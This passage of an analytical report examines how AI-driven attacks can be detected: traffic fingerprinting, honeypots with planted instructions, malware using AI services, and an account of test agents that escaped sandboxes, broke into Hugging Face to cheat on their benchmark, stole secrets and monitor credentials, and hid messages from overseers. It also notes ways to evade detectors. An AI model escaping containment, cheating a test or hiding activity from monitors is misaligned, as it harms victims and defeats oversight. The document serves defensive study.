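The difficulty of the last step depends on which agents the recordings might come from. In a closed-world test, every recording comes from an agent on a known list, and the classifier only has to pick which one. In an open-world test, some recordings come from agents not on the list, so the classifier must also detect when none of the listed agents matches. An observer on a real network always faces the open-world problem.

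The observer must also separate one conversation from all the other traffic on the connection. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user deals with one agent at a time and that the observer can tell when the conversation starts. Li and colleagues ran each task in its own isolated virtual network. Recordings from an office where 200 people share one internet connection would be much messier, so an operator would probably get lower accuracy than these experiments did. Similarly, Feng and Sakurai write that intrusion detectors based on neural networks still face serious difficulties in practical use after more than two decades of development.

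### Recognising the agent and the model

AgentPrint's main test used 7,311 recordings of 50 popular GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users have customised for particular jobs. Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of an agent's recordings that the classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. Using only traffic between the user and ChatGPT, AgentPrint scored 0.824 in the closed-world test and 0.812 in the open-world test. Including the user's other connections, such as pages loaded when the user followed an agent's link, raised the scores to 0.866 and 0.848.

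The small loss in the open-world test is only limited evidence that the classifier would work on ordinary traffic. The unfamiliar recordings came from 166 other GPTs, so the classifier never had to reject traffic from a video call or a news site. The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out each agent's special functions. Agents that mostly produced plain text were harder to tell apart, and an attacker's agent does not need to generate images or use other distinctive functions.

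The recordings came from the live ChatGPT service, so the classifier worked despite any batching and padding OpenAI applied at the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest stronger defences, such as dummy packets and deliberate changes to traffic timing, but say that fully evaluating them remains an open problem.

A larger benchmark followed in September 2026. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent 60 prompts to each of 10 open-weight models 100 times, which gave 60,000 recordings. In a closed-world test with prompts the classifier had not seen, it named the right model 95.7% of the time, where guessing would score 10%. With the model known, the traffic of the reply alone revealed which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent 67.4% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. (The paper's abstract gives somewhat higher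 figures than these main experiments.)

The most useful features described bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction. Burst features alone identified the model 94.2% of the time, compared with only 30.2% for the total volume and direction of traffic. The order and grouping of the bytes an attack sends can therefore be a much better guide to what produced them than the number of bytes.

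The benchmark concerns cloud services, but the researchers ran the models on their own server, which sent each piece of text as a separate message. A commercial service that groups and pads these pieces would probably reveal less. Pouryousef and colleagues discuss padding but did not test it. Of the several other changes they tested, two lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

| Change | Task for the classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
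|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts reworded without changing their meaning | Name one of 10 models | 93.2% | 69.5% |
| Model's randomness setting changed (worst of three settings) | Name one of 10 models | 93.2% | 75.0% |
| Number of candidate models raised from 5 to 20 | Name the model | 98.5% | 92.2% |
| Agents organised differently from those in training | Name one of 10 kinds of team task | 83.0% | 52.0% |

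An attacker could easily change the wording, the randomness setting or how the agents are organised. An observer who trained on more varied recordings might recover some of the lost accuracy, but would have to guess which variations to include.

The last row comes from a second part of the benchmark, with at least 2,838 recordings of teams of two to five agents doing tasks that ranged from fixing software bugs to analysing contracts. When the teams were organised the same way as in training, the classifier identified the kind of task about 85% of the time, even though it had not seen the particular task before. With traffic from only one agent, it was right 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised.

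This is good evidence that traffic can reveal what kind of work agents are doing. But the ten kinds of work differ in form as well as purpose. A team repairing a database sends different messages, at different intervals, from a team debating a motion. To catch an attacker, an observer may have to distinguish harmful work from harmless work that has the same form.

### Harmful work that resembles ordinary work

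The Agent Network Traffic (ANT) dataset provides a more direct test of this. Li and colleagues recorded 3,114 runs of agents on 20 tasks, producing 104 GB of traffic. Seventeen tasks were legitimate and covered four scenarios: software and data work, general questions, assessment of scientific evidence, and operating applications. The other three tasks made up a fifth scenario, cybersecurity misuse, in which agents attacked a deliberately vulnerable practice website, wrote malicious code, or tried to escape a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs). The researchers left out runs in which the model simply refused.

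Volume alone would not have picked out the misuse. Those runs averaged 74 MB each, compared with 65 MB for software and data work.

Li and colleagues then tried 13 existing methods of traffic analysis, most of them designed to recognise websites or applications. The methods used packet sizes, times and directions, with internet addresses hidden so that they could not memorise destinations. All 13 were more than 90% accurate at separating malicious runs from harmless ones, but the test contained 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones, so labelling every run harmless would have been 90.4% accurate. The table converts some of the reported rates into numbers of runs.

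| Method | Malicious runs found, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 189 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everything harmless | 0 | 0 | 90.4% |
| AWF | 3 | 3 | 90.4% |
| FlowLens | 4 | 0 | 92.3% |
| TFusion | 6 | 0 | 93.3% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 17 | 2 | 97.6% |

Seven of the 13 methods found fewer than half of the malicious runs. Four of them, including TFusion, caught nearly every attack on the practice website but none of the runs that involved malicious code or sandbox escape. Attacking a website means scanning it and sending it hostile input, which changes the traffic. An agent writing malicious code exchanges text with a model and runs programs, just as it does when writing any other code, and encryption hides the text that would show its purpose.

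The website attacks were therefore detected mainly from what the agent did to its target. A human attacker using the same scanning tools would leave similar traces, so detecting them is weak evidence that AI was involved.

Some methods did better. Deep Fingerprinting missed only three malicious runs, and Tik-Tok, which also uses packet timing, misclassified only four of the 209 runs. Tik-Tok and three others performed fairly well on all three kinds of misuse. Li and colleagues suggest that agents doing forbidden work differ from ordinary coding agents in how often they try to get past a restriction, call the model again and change strategy. A good classifier might detect those extra exchanges.

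These better results are encouraging, but 20 malicious runs are too few to confirm them. The 189 harmless runs are also too few to measure false-positive rates precisely, since a method that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true rate of about 1.6%. Deep Fingerprinting's measured rate was 1.1%. At that rate, if one agent run in 1,000 were malicious, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

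The methods were less accurate at finer distinctions. They correctly identified which of the five scenarios a run belonged to between 43.1% and 72.7% of the time. Across all the methods, 35% of the runs that assessed scientific evidence were misclassified as general question answering, since both consist largely of searching, reading and writing an answer. Li and colleagues also divided the runs into individual steps and sorted these into 47 groups, such as searching or fetching a page. Eight methods identified the right group for 35.5% to 46.2% of the steps. Labelling every step "search" would have been right 25% of the time. The ten most common groups made up 72% of the steps but more than 91% of each method's correct answers, so an observer would usually miss a rare step, even if that step was the break-in.

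### Content, and a warning about tests

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, May 2026) directly compared metadata and content in calls between agents and their tools, as a monitor would see them before encryption. In the attacks it studied, an outsider had tampered with what an agent sent to a tool or got back from it. The comparison is still useful, but it bears only indirectly on agents that carry out attacks, because here the agent was the victim.

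The main dataset had 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. One set of detectors received only metadata: the name of each tool, the length of its response, and a short code calculated from the text sent to it. Another set received a numerical summary of the text itself. Zavrak scored both sets by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The metadata detectors scored 0.64, while the content detectors scored between 0.89 and 0.975. Someone watching encrypted packets can't see even the tool names, so there is little reason to expect them to do better than the metadata detectors.

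Content did not solve the problem either. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best score was 0.784. The high scores on the first dataset may partly result from how its makers built it. All the attacked sessions came from one model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so a detector reading the text could have learned to recognise that model's style. Zavrak found no sign of this in the metadata but could not rule it out for the content.

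The metadata detector's score also depended heavily on how Zavrak divided the sessions between training and testing. Random assignment can put the same task in both sets. A detector may then learn that sessions using the calendar and file tools together were usually attacked, and recognise that combination in the test without having learned anything about attacks in general. The metadata detector scored 0.898 with random assignment, but only 0.64 when Zavrak kept all sessions of the same task in one set. The score of the content detector built in the same way fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

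This warning applies to ANT, because Li and colleagues divided the runs of each task at random among training and test sets. A method that detected attacks on the practice website had been trained on other attacks on the same website. Its score measures how well it recognises a familiar exercise, and it might do considerably worse on a new target. Pouryousef and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on prompts and team tasks that were not in the classifier's training data.

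### Presence and purpose

These studies suggest that an observer can often tell one known agent or model from another, and can sometimes tell what sort of work it is doing. Telling whether that work is an attack is much harder, unless the attack produces unusual traffic.

Even the presence of an agent is less certain than the high scores imply, because all the recordings in these studies involve language models and none of the tests measures how often other software would pass for an agent. In practice, the simplest evidence is the traffic's destination. Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT used a limited set of internet addresses over several hours, so an operator can easily list the machines that contact it. A relay or a privately run model would hide the destination, leaving the operator to rely on the traffic's rhythm.

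On some machines, detecting an agent can be enough to justify an investigation. The online shop's database server has no reason to talk to a language model, so if an agent's traffic rhythm appeared there, the shop should investigate even before it knows what the agent is doing. This could expose an intruder who had installed the controlling program on the server, or malware that used an AI service as its command channel. The same rhythm on a software developer's laptop would not suggest an attack.

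If the attacker runs the controlling program elsewhere, the shop sees the agent's actions but not the calls to the model. Li and colleagues removed the model calls from their recordings and retrained eight of the methods. Accuracy at naming the scenario fell by about 4 percentage points on average, to between 39% and 63%. The remaining traffic still gives some indication of what the agent is doing, but it consists of activity such as downloads and scans, which people and ordinary programs also produce.

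### The same leak exposes ordinary users

Anyone who can fingerprint an attacker's agent can also fingerprint other people's agents. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose use of a diagnosis agent reveals their profession. A patient's use of a medical agent might suggest an illness, and a company could watch which specialised agents a competitor uses. To see how common the risk is, they had a language model rate what using each of 12,432 GPTs would reveal about the user. It judged that 3,184 pointed directly to the user's occupation, 159 to a religious belief, 110 to a health condition and 25 to a political orientation.

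The researchers also tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. For 3,306 simulated users, the right category was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time. For 49 real participants, the figure was 69.1%, but nobody recorded their traffic. The participants picked agents from a list, and the researchers simulated the errors that traffic analysis would add. Always guessing managers, technologists, and clerical or service workers would have been right for 33 of the 49, or 67%. Long-term profiling is a plausible danger, and the simulation supports that concern, but the test with real people adds almost no evidence.

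The evidence for the risk from a single conversation is stronger, because AgentPrint's identifications used real traffic. Providers therefore have good reason to remove the leak, and every improvement they make for their users will also hide attackers' agents. The main obstacle is the extra data this requires. Suppose an agent sends 50 requests in ten minutes, each 400 KB and taking one second to send, for a total of 20 MB. To hide the timing completely, it could send 400 KB every second, even when it had no request to make, for a total of 240 MB. Padding each packet to a multiple of 32 bytes would add far less data but also hide much less.

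Leaving the leak open seems to help defenders little compared with the harm it does to everyone else. An internet provider that ran such a classifier on all its customers would collect a record of which agents many of them use. Judging by ANT, it would still miss many attackers whose work looks like programming. Li and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their methods to pry into private activity, but argue that researchers need to study the leak to defend against it.

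A company watching its own machines has a better option, because it can log its agents' tool calls, including their content, before they are encrypted. Its staff may object to that too, but they at least know who is watching and can ask for limits. An intruder's agent would not send its calls through the company's log, so the company would have to look for programs and connections that don't belong on the machine. It can do that without anyone else's traffic.

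## Hiding in ordinary services and among ordinary visitors

A company has to know which connections belong on its machines before it can find those that don't. An attacker can make those harder to find by sending commands through a service the company already uses. An attacker can also pass for an ordinary visitor on the company's public website, where many legitimate visitors are now programs too.

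### Orders through a popular website

Attackers hid command channels in ordinary web traffic long before language models existed. Criminals used to control botnets through internet chat servers, until defenders learned to detect and block the chat traffic. Few companies could block web browsing, however, and Schneier (2006), in *Hacker-Controlled Computers Hiding Better*, passed on a report that attackers had responded to the chat blocking by putting their orders on websites for the compromised machines to visit.

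One reader commented that attackers could relay orders through a popular blog over an encrypted connection. Defenders couldn't block the site without cutting off its many legitimate visitors, and they couldn't read the messages to filter them. They might not notice the compromised machine unless it produced too much traffic.

Another reader thought defenders didn't need to win this contest, because a compromised machine that perfectly imitated an uncompromised one would do nothing useful for its controller. The attacker can change how orders reach the machine, but a machine used for spam still has to send it, so defenders should watch for the spam. A third reader wanted companies to have a reliable way of knowing what was running on every computer they owned, and doubted that most did.

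### SesameOp

Nineteen years later, a real intrusion combined most of what those readers had described. In July 2025, Microsoft's incident response team was investigating attackers who had been inside an organisation's network for several months. The team found a backdoor, which it named SesameOp, that communicated with the attackers through OpenAI's Assistants interface, a service developers used to build custom assistants and store their conversations. The attackers left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, and the backdoor fetched them, carried them out and left encrypted results in the same account.

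SesameOp used OpenAI's service only to pass messages. The account made a limited number of calls and never used a model. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor*) that it had found no evidence of its models being used, and that attackers could abuse any web service in this way. For example, the agents that attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026 used a public dataset as a relay. SesameOp therefore wasn't an AI-driven attack, but it shows that AI services have become ordinary enough for attackers to hide in.

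A network operator would have seen encrypted connections to OpenAI's genuine address. If the backdoor had checked for orders every ten minutes, it would have connected 144 times a day. In an organisation whose staff and software normally made 50,000 connections a day to OpenAI, that would have added 0.3%, too little to notice in the total. Checking the age of the address wouldn't have helped either, though it might have exposed the lookalike address in the Finnish study's example.

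OpenAI could see the account's calls, though the attackers had encrypted the messages before storing them. An account that keeps storing and deleting messages without ever requesting a model response is odd, but an unfinished software project might look similar. Nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that OpenAI had noticed the account before Microsoft reported it.

Investigators found the SesameOp backdoor through evidence on the victim's machines. They had already discovered that the attackers were running programs inside Microsoft's software development tools by making those tools load malicious libraries (files of code that a program uses). They then searched for other development tools loading unusual libraries, which led them to the backdoor. It had also left small marker and error files in a temporary folder. But this search began after the victim had called in investigators,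 and Microsoft doesn't say how the intrusion was first noticed. The case suggests that a careful search can find such a backdoor, but it is weaker evidence that routine monitoring will.

Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled an access key and an account that it believed the attackers had used. When Microsoft published the case in November 2025, it included a search that other companies could run on their own records. The search lists every program that has contacted OpenAI's programming interface, along with how many connections it made, from how many machines, and on how many days.

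Such a list narrows the baseline. In a large company, it might show a web browser on 2,500 machines, a code editor on 400, and an obscure program on one server that has called OpenAI every day for two months. The last entry is worth investigating even though it hardly affects the total. SesameOp would have been harder to spot because it ran inside a legitimate development tool and would probably have appeared under that tool's name. An analyst would have needed to know that the tool has no reason to contact OpenAI.

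### Malware that asks a model for help

Some malware uses a language model. LameHug sends descriptions of tasks to a model hosted by Hugging Face, then runs the commands it gets back on the victim's machine. Ukraine's national computer emergency team reported in July 2025 that attackers had emailed LameHug to government officials. PromptFlux, which Google described in November 2025, uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's own code so that virus scanners won't recognise it. Google judged that PromptFlux was still being tested and could not yet break into a network.

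Akamai found a program that disguises its messages to the attackers' server as requests to a chat model. It sends them to a web address with the same ending that developers commonly use for chat models.

| Malware | Part played by AI | What a network observer could see | What remained on the machine | Documented victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | None; an AI company's service relayed the orders | Encrypted connections to OpenAI | Development tools loading unusual libraries; temporary files | One organisation, unnamed |
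| LameHug | A model wrote commands | Encrypted connections to Hugging Face; stolen data leaving for other servers | The program, its stored requests to the model, and the information it had gathered | Ukrainian officials received it; how many lost data is unclear |
| PromptFlux | A model rewrote the malware | Encrypted connections to Google's Gemini service | Rewritten copies of the program; a log of the model's answers | None |
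| Akamai's find | None; the requests imitated those sent to a model | Connections to an unfamiliar address in Tencent's cloud; badly formed requests, if the observer could read them | Files in a shared folder; in some cases a scheduled task or a new administrator account | None named |

LameHug and PromptFlux, the two programs that use a model, have to send the provider readable text describing the commands or code they need, because the model can't answer a request it can't read. SesameOp's operators could encrypt everything they stored with OpenAI because nobody at OpenAI's end had to understand it. LameHug and PromptFlux also have to carry their requests, and usually a key for the service, inside their own files, where an analyst can find them. If the provider cancels the key, the malware loses its source of commands or new code until the attacker supplies a new one.

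Neither program is an AI-driven attack, because its author decided the plan in advance and the model only fills in one part. That takes only a few short requests, whereas an agent needed 30 million tokens or more for AISI's simulated network attack. A provider could never pick out so few requests by volume and would have to recognise their content.

The malware Akamai found was much less well disguised than SesameOp. A normal request to a chat model includes an access key, the name of a model, and a list of messages. The malware left out all three and sent a block of encoded text instead. No formal standard requires the usual format, but Akamai looked at 151 chat interfaces its customers used and found that every conversation broadly followed the same pattern. Anyone able to read the malware's requests could therefore have separated them from real ones with a simple rule.

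Many companies can't read this traffic because it is encrypted and they don't decrypt it at a gateway. They would see only the server's name, which had nothing to do with any well-known AI provider. The imitation is most useful against an observer who can read the full web address but doesn't look at the message, or who expects AI traffic to go to unusual destinations. It also didn't hide the file itself. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many virus scanners, already listed the file as malicious when Akamai found it while hunting for malware that uses language models.

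Akamai found this program while searching through malicious files, and Microsoft found SesameOp while examining compromised machines. Both methods were likely to turn up files rather than traffic, so these discoveries are weak evidence of how often traffic reveals such malware.

### When the visitor is a program

The shop in the earlier example can search its own servers but not its visitors' computers. Websites have long relied on a rough rule that helpful programs, such as those that index pages for search engines, only read pages, so a program that submits forms or tries to sign in is suspicious. TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed*, which covers research by the security company Radware, explains why AI agents break this rule. An agent that books a hotel room for its user has to submit forms, so a website that wants the booking has to let it.

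Cequence, which sells protection against unwanted automated traffic, has tracked the change among the businesses it protects. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that the share of established AI agents' visits that involved signing in, booking, buying, paying or managing an account rose from 1.4% in May 2026 to 13% in November. For Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September, the share was 51% in the first 30 days.

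Cequence's customers aren't a random sample of websites, and the company benefits if businesses worry about automated visitors. DataDome, a competitor with different customers but the same commercial interest, also saw rapid growth, with monthly AI traffic to login pages rising more than eightfold in the first half of 2026 (Help Net Security, *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test*, 2026).

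Growth like this makes a once-useful detector much less reliable. Suppose a website gets 100,000 visits a month from genuine agents, plus 100 from attackers' programs, and flags any program that does more than read. At the May rate, it would flag 1,400 harmless visits and 100 malicious ones, so about 7% of its alarms would be real. At the November rate, it would flag 13,000 harmless visits, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real, even though the attackers' behavior hadn't changed.

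### Borrowed names

Browsers and other programs normally identify themselves to a website with a short text called a user-agent string, which can contain any name. Over one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent, according to Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*. The visits came from criminals testing stolen pairs of usernames and passwords, a technique known as credential stuffing. There were about one and a half times as many of these visits as Cequence counted from all genuine agents across five industries that week.

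The disguise was easy to detect because every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error, which no shopping agent would do for a week. The rate of visits was less revealing, since 414,210 in a week is about one every second and a half, and a popular agent service could easily send more.

Cequence also counted visits from quieter impostors, which used agents' names while looking for configuration files, keys and administrators' pages. These visits grew from fewer than 30 a day in May to a peak of about 1,450 a day in mid-October. Of the visits made under the names of agents run by the AI search company Perplexity, 63% were searches of this kind. Cequence warned that any program can use these names, so the figure isn't evidence against Perplexity.

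Companies that run AI agents can make them harder to impersonate. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026) reports that Google publishes the internet addresses its agent uses and is experimenting with a protocol for authenticating it. A website can then block a visitor that claims to be Google's agent but connects from a different address. This check confirms who runs the agent, but it can't detect a malicious user. Someone with a stolen password could still ask a genuine agent to sign in and copy the account's order history.

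These cases show that criminals find agents' names useful as cover. They don't show that AI drove the attacks, because an ordinary script can try passwords and look for exposed files. Residential proxies are a more important disguise than false names. Cequence (2026) wrote in June that the attacks it sees every day still rely mainly on these proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections so that it seems to come from ordinary homes. Many attackers may not need a disguise at all. DataDome tested popular websites with ten simulated bots and found that 65.3% of the sites detected none of them, while only 2.4% stopped or challenged all ten.

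### Agents that look like browsers

Some harmless agents don't identify themselves. In September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of automated traffic appeared at a major telephone company that Cequence protects. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, completed the extra security step, read bills and added phones to shopping carts while presenting themselves as ordinary desktop browsers.

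This traffic stood out when a new browser version came out. The telephone company's human customers took about two weeks to move to it, but the share of this traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% in roughly 48 hours. Individual people don't update that closely together, so one operator was probably managing the browsers centrally. Help Net Security doesn't name the agent. Meta's Muse would fit, since Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as running on virtual machines in Meta's cloud with a built-in browser, but other companies could run an agent the same way.

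Cequence's system scored more than 270,000 of these transactions as automated but harmless, and the telephone company let them continue under monitoring. An attacker could benefit from this, because a single hostile agent making 300 requests a day would add between 1% and 1.6% to traffic that already varied by thousands of requests from day to day.

The company could see this pattern only by looking at thousands of visitors together. Nobody could have identified one of those browsers by itself, because many people install an update on the first day. This sort of evidence would expose an attacker who ran a large fleet of identical browsers, at least until the attacker learned to update them gradually, but it would never expose one agent using one stolen password.

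### Logins that scored as human

Cequence reports that it blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one consumer brand in 31 days, and that about 82% of them scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. From these figures alone, the attack looks huge and nearly invisible.

Cequence's original account, *When AI Agents Become Bots* (Harrell, June 2026), describes something milder. It attributes the attempts to a free software library that AI assistants, home automation systems and similar tools used to log in to the platform for real account holders and fetch their data. The logins were unauthorised because the platform hadn't agreed to this route, although the account holders apparently had. Harrell, Cequence's director of product marketing, argues that intent makes no difference, since uncontrolled access at that volume costs money and puts personal data at risk. That may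 be a good reason to block the traffic, but the case doesn't show how well criminals hide.

It does offer good evidence about which disguises fail. The library's maintainers and users publicly discussed their attempts to get past the blocks. They rotated through ten user-agent strings, rewrote other identifying details, moved from rented cloud machines to their own, and finally used software to control a real browser. Harrell says none of it worked, because Cequence was looking at cookies, the small pieces of data a website uses to recognise a visitor. A person's browser collects cookies as it moves from page to page, but the library went straight to the login point without collecting them. This difference accounted for 3.09 million of the blocks.

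Cequence also misled the library's users by sometimes letting a blocked program through for a while, so that useless changes seemed to help. An attacker who can't tell which change worked has to guess what the detector measures.

Harrell doesn't report how many ordinary customers the same test blocked. Without that number, readers can't work out what share of the alarms were correct. A vendor has little incentive to publish the number if it is unflattering.

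### Planted instructions and fast replies

Distinguishing programs from people is a different problem from distinguishing language models from both people and other programs. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, built a honeypot to detect language models. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe a decoy server with weak security that accepts SSH connections, the usual way to log in to a remote machine and type commands. They ran it on ten internet addresses in several countries, gave some of them names that suggested government systems, and listed them in search engines that hackers use.

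For the first of the honeypot's two tests, the researchers planted instructions addressed to a language model in the server's login message, its files and its replies to common commands. The instructions are to do something harmless but unusual, such as entering a made-up command. An ordinary attack script ignores them, but a model may obey. If the visitor complies, the honeypot prompts it to reveal the instructions it was originally given.

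A curious person might also comply with the first test, so the second measures response speed. In the researchers' own trials, agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read and type. Speed alone can't identify an AI agent, because most ordinary scripts also answer in under 1.7 seconds.

In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. Reworr and Volkov describe two of the eight. One obeyed the planted instruction and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, though it didn't reveal its original instructions. The other also obeyed but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and they think it was probably a person.

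By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* had recorded 16,629,593 interactions. Fourteen had passed the first test, and three of those had passed both. The 14 came from seven internet addresses, two of them close together, so fewer than seven attackers may have been involved.

Three in 16.6 million is about one in 5.5 million. The true share of agents is probably higher, because the tests counted an agent as a script if it ignored the planted text and as a person if it took ten seconds to answer. Even if the tests missed 99 agents for every one they caught, agents would account for only about one interaction in 55,000. Attacking agents were almost certainly rare on randomly exposed servers up to the end of 2025. The count is much weaker evidence about carefully chosen targets, as Reworr and Volkov acknowledge, and it doesn't cover 2026, when Symantec's decoy caught a far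 more elaborate agent.

Both tests are easy to weaken. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a LessWrong post about the honeypot, acknowledges that an attacker could add human-like delays and that the planted instructions would need regular updates. Adding ten seconds to each of 1,000 commands would lengthen an attack by less than three hours. The post expresses more confidence in the planted instructions, arguing that a defender only needs to make a model behave differently from a script, which should be easier than making it do something harmful.

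Traps can also obstruct an agent. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a study presented at the USENIX security conference, describes 15 techniques for misleading or stopping attacking agents, most of which don't rely on planted instructions. The defences protected all 11 practice machines in the study's tests. Attackers who knew about the traps might do better, and a company that uses agents to maintain its own servers would have to make sure the traps didn't catch those too.

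### Eleven addresses in 22 seconds

A real command record, if somebody has kept it, can give stronger evidence of an agent than a quick test. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that Sysdig considers the first it has captured in which an agent did the work after the initial break-in. On 10 May 2026, an attacker used a known weakness to enter a server running marimo, a tool for writing and running Python programs. The attacker took two cloud credentials from the server and used them to fetch another key from the owner's cloud account. The attacker then used that key to enter an internal server and copy a database from it. Clark names no victim and doesn't say whether the system was a customer's or a decoy.

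Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the timestamps run from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23, nearly 69 minutes. The attack paused for about 48 of those minutes between the first server and the cloud account. The last stage, from the first login on the internal server to the final database query, took 113 seconds.

The attacker sent 12 calls to the cloud account through 11 different addresses in 22 seconds, and then spread eight sessions on the internal server over six addresses. The addresses belonged to Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. A detector that counted calls from each address would have recorded only one or two from each, too few to look suspicious. But all eight sessions used the same key, so a detector that grouped activity by key would have recorded one key in use from six addresses in under two minutes.

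Clark doesn't treat speed or the use of many addresses as evidence of AI, because a good script can produce both. The argument for an agent rests on four other signs:

1. The attacker asked for database tables that seem to have been guessed. One of them doesn't exist in the application that the rest of the list resembled, and nothing on the server identified the real application.
2. A note in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", appeared among the commands.
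3. The commands separated and shortened their output in ways that suit a program reading it, and a language model with limited room in particular.
4. Later commands used passwords and file names that had appeared in the results of earlier ones.

Clark concedes that a careful person could write commands with the features in the third sign, and that an elaborate script could do what the fourth describes. The improvised table list is harder to explain this way, since someone preparing a script would normally know what they were looking for. A person could also have used a model to write each batch of commands and pasted them in, though this is less likely because the commands were sent through six addresses within two minutes. An agent is the best explanation of the final stage, but the evidence doesn't show who chose the target or what happened during the 48-minute pause.

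Palisade's timing test might have got this case wrong. Clark says the attacker sent a new block of commands about every ten seconds, much slower than 1.7 seconds and close to the pace of the visitor that Reworr and Volkov judged to be human. The signs that persuaded Clark were in the content of the commands, so a network operator watching encrypted sessions would not have seen them.

Clark expects familiar command sequences to become less useful for detection because agents write different commands for each target. Clark recommends watching for what the attacker is trying to achieve, such as reading credentials or copying a database. The reader who commented on botnets in 2006 gave the same advice.

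Following it here would have required a fast response. The burst of cloud calls ended about three minutes before the attacker first logged in to the internal server. The database might have been safe if an automatic rule had suspended the credential and replaced the stored key when that one credential requested the key from 11 addresses. But Amazon's activity log can take minutes to show a call, so even that rule might have acted too late. After the first login on the internal server, the owner had 83 seconds before the first database query. A program could have closed the session in that time, but a person would hardly have had time to read the alert.

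## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two companies had days rather than seconds to notice an AI-driven attack. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, with its usual safeguards switched off. The models ran as agents in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. Without being told to, some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them cheat on the test.

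This is probably the best-documented AI-driven attack, because the operator, the victim and outside investigators all published accounts. OpenAI's technical report names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that carried out most of the attack. The agents escaped through Artifactory, a program that stored software packages for them to install. They exploited previously unknown weaknesses in it to make it fetch things from the internet for them. They then uploaded datasets designed to exploit Hugging Face's workers, the programs that process datasets on its servers. The datasets first made the workers expose passwords and later made them run the agents' commands. The agents ran code on 41 workers and copied four private code repositories.

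### What each company could see

Both companies had evidence of the agents' activity well before they understood it. The table lists the main traces, with times in UTC.

| Date | Trace | Who could see it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents leave each other messages as files in Artifactory and reach the internet | OpenAI | A team noticed around this date, but the messages continued |
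| 27 June | A port sweep, which checks machines for ways to connect to them, sets off an alert | OpenAI | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 4 July | Artifactory fails after sustained activity by agents | OpenAI | Staff took it offline the next day, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents put messages in the names of directories | OpenAI, if anyone read the names | Nothing until responders shut the channel on 20 July |
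| 11–13 July | Hijacked workers check a public dataset for commands every five seconds | Hugging Face, and anyone who found the dataset | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Unusual identity-related calls from accounts linked to Artifactory set off an alert | OpenAI | Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The same stolen credentials appear in both companies' investigations | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | They connected the two incidents |

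### Alerts that didn't stop the tests

The early traces support the view that a large group of agents is hard to miss. OpenAI's staff found the message board at least twice before the break-in at Hugging Face, and on 5 July they discovered that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. Yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand why the messages mattered.

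OpenAI doesn't explain why its responders let the run continue on 27 June. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack. A port sweep would be alarming in an accounting department, but it looks normal during a hacking test. The responders correctly identified the source of the activity, which may have made it seem harmless. Model providers have a similar problem with security testers.

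Stopping the run over a false alarm would probably only have delayed some research, so OpenAI could have acted on much weaker evidence than it would need to close a customer's account. It has since moved towards acting on weaker evidence. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find something concerning, and it expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

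Staff responded more slowly to the alert on 19 July, taking five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI and took control of one of its servers. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

Computing use would not have exposed the agents, because OpenAI had approved the runs and expected the load. It had started tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which joined the main message board. If each of those 1,200 used 100 million tokens, the earlier rule suggests they would have kept about 100 accelerators busy for four and a half days. An outside attacker would have had to pay for that computing or steal it.

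A narrower baseline might have helped more. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents stuck on unsolved tasks would have been a good group to watch.

### Messages in directory names

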